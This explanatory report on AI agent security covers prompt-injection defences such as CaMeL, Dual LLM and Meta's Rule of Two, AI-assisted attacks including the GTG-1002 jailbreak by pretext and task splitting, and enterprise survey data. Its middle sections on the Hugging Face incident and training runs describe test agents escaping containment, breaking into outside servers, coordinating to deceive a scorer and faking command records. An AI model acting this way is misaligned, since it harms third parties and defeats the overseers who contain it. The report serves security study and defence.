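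OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a company's invoice-processing agent that discovers the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to pay for a renewal so that it can continue its work. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the agent's limit. But renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do, and only the company can decide who may sign contracts on its behalf.

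This division of responsibility is sound, although OpenAI has an interest in it because it leaves customers answerable for the permissions they grant. Vendors also affect the risk, and the Gray Swan results suggest that customers can reduce it by choosing a more resistant model.

### Permissions and sandboxes

Access control restricts each user or program to the files and functions it has permission to use. Zhu and colleagues doubted it would help much with assistants, because nobody can tell in advance which data and tools an open-ended request will require. Developers may therefore give an agent access to everything it might need.

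Permissions work better when a company grants them for one task at a time. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private project. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but not to add the change to the finished product. A file in the project contains a planted instruction to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Even if the agent obeys, the system that stores the code blocks both changes. The agent could still waste time or propose something harmful, but the product is protected even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. The example is an illustration, not a measured result.

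Passwords need separate protection. A sponsored article in SC Media by the security company Sophos describes keeping them in a program outside the agent. The agent writes a request and the other program adds the password, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal it. But if the agent also chooses where the request goes, an attacker can have the password sent to another server. A stricter design lets the agent choose only from a short list of fixed operations. Sophos found no single project that offered all of this.

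A sandbox restricts the files and network connections that a program can reach. Zhu and colleagues compared agents with Adobe Flash, a program for animated web content that was connected to so much other software that isolating it meant losing features. Sandboxing has since become the most widely available protection for agents, according to Sophos, although many products leave it off by default. The documentation for one agent, OpenClaw, says its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but still limits the damage.

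Sandboxes are good at protecting resources the agent doesn't need, but they don't stop an attacker from misusing the ones it does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, a prompt injection can still make the agent email confidential data to a stranger. To prevent that, the system has to track where the recipient's address came from.

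### Separating the planner from the reader

One way to protect an agent is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a label. The privileged model can use that label to have the software display the summary, without reading the summary itself.

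This stops a planted instruction from changing the plan, but not from changing the data the plan uses. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some notes, text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the right document to the wrong person.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system that addresses this flaw. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as a record attached to each piece of data, stating where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model writes its plan as a small program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program, tracks the capabilities and checks a set of rules before it uses any tool.

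### One request through CaMeL

Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. If an attacker wrote that email, it could contain an instruction to supply a different address.

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a program with three steps, which are to fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder to that address. This fixes the plan before either model has seen the email.
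2. The interpreter fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and requires an answer in the form of an email address. The planted instruction works, and the model returns the attacker's address. It cannot send anything itself, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter stores the address. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the record of an untrusted source.
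5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email, which allows only trusted recipients. The attacker's address is not on the user's list, so the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

If the email had been genuine and Bob's address had been on the list, the reminder would have gone out without a confirmation prompt. If the user had asked to send a confidential document, the interpreter could also have checked whether the recipient was allowed to read it.

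In this example, the injection fails even though it completely fools a model. Rewording it doesn't help the attacker, because the rule depends on where the address came from, not on the email's content. This is the main difference from a filter, where each rewording gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

The protection has limits. The planted text could make the quarantined model return another colleague's address from the trusted list, which would send the reminder to the wrong person. It could also put false information into a summary, and the user might believe it. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe, so it does not help someone who pastes in an attacker's text. Tallam and Miller add that information can leak without passing through a tool's inputs. For example, if the number of times a program contacts a website equals a secret number, the site's owner can learn the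 secret by counting the visits.

The rules also apply to one action at a time, so they cannot easily enforce requirements about what must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident resolved or passed on before its agent finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. It can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer without approval and request a better one from the privileged model. It has to simplify loops to check every path, so it may also reject some safe plans.

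### What protection costs in usefulness

He and colleagues compared several defences on the same tasks. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five kinds of injection.

| Defence | Injections that succeeded | User's task completed during an attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
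| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| He and colleagues' retrained model | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

With CaMeL, the agent's task completion rate was about 4 percentage points lower on ordinary tasks and 7 points lower during attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose slightly on ordinary tasks, from 40.2% to 41.2%, but fell from 33.1% to 28.0% during attacks. He et al. attribute the losses to CaMeL blocking legitimate actions because they depend on outside data.

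The retrained model scores best in every column, but the injections were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be. CaMeL's result should change less when attackers adapt, because rewording an injection cannot alter a plan that already exists, but this comparison did not test that.

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the same set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. This figure is weak evidence, because they give none for an unprotected agent and their reference for it leads to a paper on a different subject. They say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that an assistant reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be smaller, which avoids some of the extra computation and delay. Willison notes that it could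 run on the user's computer, which would keep private data away from the company that runs the larger model.

People also have to write and maintain these rules. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

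### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler method that needs no special interpreter. It allows an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also applies to sabotage because its last property includes changes such as deleting files.

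In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer could let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or require the user's approval before it writes to untrusted recipients. Any one of these would stop a spam email from making the assistant forward the user's mail. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

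The Rule of Two is easy to apply because it ignores the details that CaMeL tracks, but this makes it less precise. Under the rule, one email from a stranger restricts the whole session. CaMeL restricts only the data from that email, so the assistant could still send an unrelated message without asking.

Meta does not claim that an agent with only two of the properties is always safe. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious results of an injection, but an agent that follows the rule can still give the user false information or make mistakes of its own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel calls the rule a helpful heuristic but says that researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. An email assistant restricted to trusted senders, for instance, might still read a stranger's text forwarded by a colleague.

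### Adoption and open-ended tasks

Few products use the stronger designs. SC Media's article, available in August 2026, says that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. Sophos sells security products, so it has a reason to argue that customers need other protection in the meantime. But it also describes trial projects that failed because the restrictions kept agents from doing anything useful, which may partly explain the slow adoption.

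The main objection to granting permissions in advance is that the user's request doesn't always determine the steps. CaMeL works well when it does. But if a user tells an assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks, the right steps depend on the email, which the privileged model is not allowed to read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, described in Willison (2025), proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and argues that the extra security is worth this limitation.

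The usual compromise is to ask the user for approval whenever a task needs something new. Tallam and Miller propose letting the agent read public information freely, but requiring quick confirmation before it changes the user's files and stronger approval before it sends email or money. This limits the number of requests, but people who see many of them tend to approve them without reading. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while tired from a flight. Meta acknowledges that approval does not suit agents that work in the background, where a request would interrupt the user or go unanswered.

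The objection is weaker for much of the work that companies want to automate. An agent that processes invoices or answers questions about deliveries does similar things every day, so a company can write its permissions once and refine them as exceptions arise. A personal assistant with access to someone's whole mailbox has no such routine, and its owner is less likely to have anyone who can write the rules.

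## What can generative models do as attackers?

Security research on predictive models focused on protecting the models, which were seldom a danger to other people. An image classifier gives a criminal little more than a label. A spammer might use a copy of a spam filter to test messages before sending them, but still has to write the messages. A language model can write them, and an agent can also send them, read the replies and try any passwords that victims give away.

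Speakers at Google's 2023 workshop expected much of this. Barrett and colleagues list phishing, faked video and attacks in which several models take different roles, such as planning, scanning for weaknesses and extracting stolen data. They also thought that generative AI would let people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks. The examples available that year were more modest. WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots built for crime, helped people write fraudulent business emails and build phishing sites. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned machine-written answers because its moderators could not keep up with them.

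Debar and colleagues acknowledged the threat of misuse but set it aside in their account of model security. They wrote that attackers use models "mostly as an accelerator for development", much as legitimate programmers do. If so, defenders face the same attackers as before, but those attackers work faster.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

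The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences. This exploited the similarity between defensive and offensive work, which makes cyber jailbreaks hard to prevent. The table shows Anthropic's account of how the work was divided between Claude and the people directing it.

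| Stage | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed hundreds of services | Gave the initial instruction |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
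| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in that needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. Anthropic estimates from the number, speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but does not explain how it counted a unit of work. The percentage also does not reflect how important each task was. For example, choosing a government agency as the target takes only a moment but determines the rest of the attack.

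Most of this account comes only from Anthropic, which sells the model it describes as so capable. The company named no victims and gave no evidence for its attribution to China. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others criticised it for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has accessed their systems. Beaumont also doubted that the attackers had invented anything new. Anthropic itself said that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, which supports his doubt.

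Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These doubts are stronger reasons to question how new and independent the operation was than to question whether it happened, since Anthropic was admitting that a foreign government's hackers had used prompts to get past its model's safeguards. The campaign also wasn't the last of its kind. Malpedia, an online library of malicious software, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 designations in the style of GTG-1002, although they may not all refer to cyberattacks.

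### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that can be used to test what a model can do without people approving its actions. The UK AI Security Institute built one called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. The Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

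In April 2026, the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to finish, and it completed 22 steps on average. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models or to estimate their success rates precisely. If attempts are independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

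The range was also easier to attack than many real networks. It had no staff trying to stop the intruder, it lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute said it could not tell from these results whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The results are good evidence that a model can link many steps into one attack. GTG-1002's operators had still relied on their own software and approvals to do this.

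### Phishing and faked video calls

Fraud requires less technical skill than breaking into a network, and models became good at it sooner. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, divided into four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails written by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails from an AI system that researched each recipient online and wrote the email without human help. When a person could correct the system's work, the rate was 56%.

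The experiment had about 25 people in each group, too few to detect small differences between the experts and the model. A click is also only the first stage of a theft. But the clear difference from generic phishing suggests that criminals can now send thousands of people the kind of tailored message that an expert used to have to write individually.

Faked video has already led to a large documented loss. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters after a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arup said nobody had broken into its computer systems. Criminals had impersonated executives by email and telephone for years, but seeing several familiar faces on a call would have reassured many people who distrusted an email.

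Software that detects machine-made content offers limited protection. Barrett and colleagues point out that paraphrasing a generated text can defeat the detectors. A company can protect itself better by requiring staff to confirm large payments through a separate channel, which works whether the caller is AI-generated or a human impostor.

### Does "accelerator" still describe it?

The accelerator view fits some of this evidence. The phishing system matched experts without surpassing them, and GTG-1002 used familiar tools and methods. But GTG-1002's operators mostly reviewed work that Claude had done, whereas an accelerator would help people do the work themselves. A small team can therefore attack more targets at once, because people are needed only for the main decisions.

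Anthropic also says that less experienced groups could now carry out large attacks of this type. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that claim, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. An experienced operator can recognise when Claude has made up a password or presented publicly available information as a discovery, but a beginner might not.

Defenders have gained from the same abilities. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign, and models can find unknown software flaws for developers to repair. One repair can protect every user who installs it, but attackers benefit when repairs are slow because they need only one system that still has the flaw. Barrett and colleagues expected several years of uncertainty over which side would gain more, and these cases do not settle the question.

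### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other developers. In August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. A researcher from Redwood Research, another research organisation, took part in METR's inquiry.

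The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents from accessing the internet or one another. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

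The trouble had begun two months earlier, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | By this date, agents have reached the internet without permission; an internal team notices some of this activity at around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over the shared service |
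| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents overload the service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
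| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and copied some private data to public pages. They went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the software, but the change never entered the product.

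The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised. The agents stored tools and stolen data in someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

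### Seven hundred agents and an impossible test

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

Many agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents seldom gave up. They were more likely to use the board when a task was difficult and when OpenAI allowed them more computation.

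Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without exploiting the software. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some posted assignments for others, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn how scoring worked. METR thinks that a single agent, even a long-running one, could not have achieved several of the results.

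The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR thinks they mainly sought information about the scorer. METR used software to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
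|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail, and the first two are so common that the reports differ mainly in emphasis. On either account, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had calculated.

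Transcripts published in August show that at least some agents considered whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of its task, then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. METR reports that agents generally recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. In it, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

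At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed interest in altering records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes.

METR's inquiry had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents or exaggerated how well they coordinated. It adds that people could not have done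 a similar investigation in the available time without AI, so the model also helped defenders. The work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

### A threat model with nobody in it

The questions in a threat model have sensible answers for GTG-1002, but not for the attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About 700 agents that OpenAI had started for another purpose |
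| What does the attacker want? | Intelligence from chosen organisations | A passing score on a test |
| What does the attacker know? | What the operators and Claude have found out about each target | Anything that an agent has posted on the message board |
| What can the attacker change? | Systems that the operators approve for attack | Any system that an agent manages to reach |

Knowing a human attacker's goal helps a defender decide which systems need the most protection. A bank expects thieves because it has money. Hugging Face had no comparable reason to expect an attack from agents trying to pass OpenAI's test, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen it as a target. The risk of exposure or prosecution deters some human attackers but has no obvious effect on an agent whose run will end in a few days.

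OpenAI's precautions did not account for cooperation between agents with separate tasks. Its technical report says that agents could combine discoveries, credentials and permissions into attacks that someone assessing each weakness separately might miss. The agents also influenced one another. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles an indirect prompt injection, except that no outsider wrote the message.

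The closest precedent in conventional security may be the computer worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. He did not mean it to do damage, but it spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. The worm could use only the methods Morris had programmed into it, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities. When OpenAI closed one route in early July, the agents found others within days.

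For Hugging Face, an ordinary threat model worked better. Someone was using exposed credentials and software flaws to enter its systems, and its staff could respond without knowing who or why. They cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised its agents might be responsible. OpenAI likewise concludes that established controls such as limited permissions and separated networks remain vital, but that companies should use several independent controls and assume any one of them can fail. It also expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately.

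### Were these only misconfigured tests?

A company could reply that such incidents come from badly set-up tests and reveal little about the products it sells. This argument is most persuasive for the cases Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the company blamed a "configuration error" that had left the models connected to the internet.

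Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three had wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. A model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is doing its assigned task, so the main fault lies with whoever connected it to real targets. But the earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it only in July, after another company's disclosure prompted a search.

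Anthropic found the three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one in 47,000 runs, but it doesn't measure how often a model with internet access attacks a real organisation. Only runs with a route to the internet could have produced such an incident, and the total doesn't show how many had one.

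The reply is weaker for OpenAI. Its environment had flaws, and the impossible tasks were a mistake in the test, but the agents got out by defeating controls meant to contain them. Similar behaviour had also appeared outside cybersecurity tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach, so it tried to compromise an internal service to get them. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI's training software rewarded the agent for completing the task, which could make similar behaviour more likely.

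OpenAI found in its review that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Correcting the network settings would have contained the agents but not removed this tendency. METR also notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards and refers to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

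People noticed some of this in time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The staff who handled the outage on 5 July did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen agents using one in late May.

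OpenAI's best defence is that its customers do not use models in this condition. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its Codex product could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. METR did not test these safeguards, but thinks OpenAI's usual cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

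These results, if outsiders can confirm them, are a reason to expect fewer incidents from the released products. They are less reassuring about large groups of agents, because hundreds of agents can depend on the work of a few. A single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, then shared both with the rest. Product safeguards also do not protect anyone from the tests themselves, in which developers deliberately run their most capable models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face had no part in setting up OpenAI's test and could not make it safer.

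## How far does security practice lag behind deployment?

Most organisations that use generative AI buy access to another company's model. They cannot change the model, so their security depends on which tools they approve, what data and permissions they give those tools, and how soon they hear about flaws. Critics say companies have adopted the technology much faster than they have learned to secure it. Adoption is fairly easy to measure, but security practice is harder because most of the evidence is what companies report about themselves.

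### Adoption since 2022

In September 2026, less than four years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in which the survey question stayed the same, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. *The state of AI in 2026*, published that month by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

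McKinsey's figure is the most relevant to security because a large company that scales agents gives them access to its own systems, whereas a weekly ChatGPT user may just have asked for a recipe.

### One model behind many products

Few companies train their own models, so one model may run inside thousands of products and pass on its weaknesses to all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 products, and attackers have a 1% chance of discovering a serious flaw in any given model this year. The table compares two extreme cases.

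| | Each product has its own model | All products share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Products affected, on average | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no product is affected | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that every product is affected | practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same, but sharing a model replaces frequent small failures with rare ones that affect every product at once. It also gives attackers a reason to spend months on one model. Real products fall between these extremes because their tools and permissions differ, and a flaw in the model may do little harm in a product that can only display text. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat one model often work on others, so spreading products across several models helps less than the table suggests. An advantage of sharing is that one repair to a hosted model protects every customer.

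Many products also rely on the same software to connect to models. Help Net Security reports that CrewAI, DSPy, Microsoft GraphRAG and dozens of other agent frameworks use LiteLLM, the package that attackers compromised in March 2026.

### The gap before ChatGPT

Companies were already neglecting machine-learning security before 2022. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, speaking to a model developer and the person responsible for security at each. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

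One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the big technology companies had already tested their machine-learning libraries against attack, and some organisations expected vendors to secure the machine-learning services they sold. Ten organisations said data poisoning would hurt them most, while only two chose adversarial examples, the field's standard research problem.

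The sample was small, included no start-ups, and consisted mostly of organisations in the United States or Europe. But 22 of the organisations worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so the average company was probably no better prepared. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a separate study of 72 practitioners, which also found low awareness because functionality came first.

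### Breaches and access controls

The most detailed recent figures come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathers the data, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses the work. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach targeting AI models or applications. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, gives the figure as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. The share among organisations in general must be lower, because the study includes only those that had a breach.

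The rise from 13% to 21%, an increase of about 60%, does not show that companies became more careless, because they may also have used more AI. If their use grew by the same proportion, each deployment was no more likely to suffer a breach than before. McKinsey's figure for large companies scaling agents rose by 48% over roughly the same period.

The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). A company can fix either without changing the model. Some organisations also reported prompt injection, at an average cost of $5.89 million. These reports are the best available sign that prompt injection has had real victims, but the organisations are anonymous and outsiders cannot check what happened. Ponemon also extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records.

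According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, and only 40% of all organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. The two questions may not have measured the same thing.

| | Organisations | Had an AI breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access controls on AI | 241 | 10 | 4% |
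| Without | 361 | 116 | 32% |

The eightfold difference is probably exaggerated, because a company that has just suffered a breach is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper". Companies with access controls may also be more careful in other ways.

### Two surveys that disagree

IBM's figures suggest that practice got worse. Emerging Europe compares six controls that the study measured in both years.

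| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Software for governing AI | 39% | 33% |
| Governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

The share of organisations with a finished AI policy also fell, from 37% to 32%. The share with no policy fell too, because many more organisations were still writing one. Audits may be rarer than the table implies, because IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organisations that already had a policy. If the 2026 figure has the same base, only about 9% of the whole sample ran such audits.

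The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* suggests that security practice is improving. The share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. It surveyed 804 executives, academics and public officials in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

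Both trends could be real. IBM's study includes only organisations that suffered a breach, and an assessment is easier to start than a programme of audits and training. In the Forum's survey, 24% of organisations assessed a tool only once. Neither survey followed a fixed group of companies. Ponemon chose its sample by judgement and acknowledges a bias towards organisations with mature security programmes, so changes of five or six percentage points are weak evidence of a trend. The two surveys did find gaps of similar size, with 35% of organisations in IBM's study having no AI policy and about a third of those in the Forum's having no process for checking AI tools before use.

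Some widely quoted figures measure only opinion. In the Forum's survey, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The figure reflects security leaders' concerns, not how often attackers exploit such vulnerabilities.

### Confidential data in unapproved chatbots

Employees can expose data without any attacker. If an analyst pastes a customer list into a consumer chatbot, the provider receives it and may store it or, depending on its terms, use it for training. Access controls on the list don't prevent this, because the analyst is allowed to read it.

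Security staff call the use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI". Emerging Europe reports that it was involved in 43% of cases in IBM's 2026 study, up from 20%, and that 49% of the incidents led to lost or compromised data. Part of the increase may come from different definitions, since IBM's 2025 release described the 20% as the share of organisations with a breach due to shadow AI, while Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents.

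A company can have a written policy and still not know which AI tools its staff use. Emerging Europe recommends looking for these tools in network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. AI agents are also hard to track because each needs its own credentials. Only 46% of organisations in IBM's study said they secured machine and agent credentials in their AI work.

### Can a model's weakness get a CVE number?

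Flaws in ordinary software receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Suppliers and customers use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw and to check whether it affects them. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register machine-learning flaws in a similar system.

Vulnerability databases now list some flaws in products that contain a model. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lists a flaw in the software project platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private discussion. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 6.4 out of 10 and lists the affected versions, so customers know what to replace.

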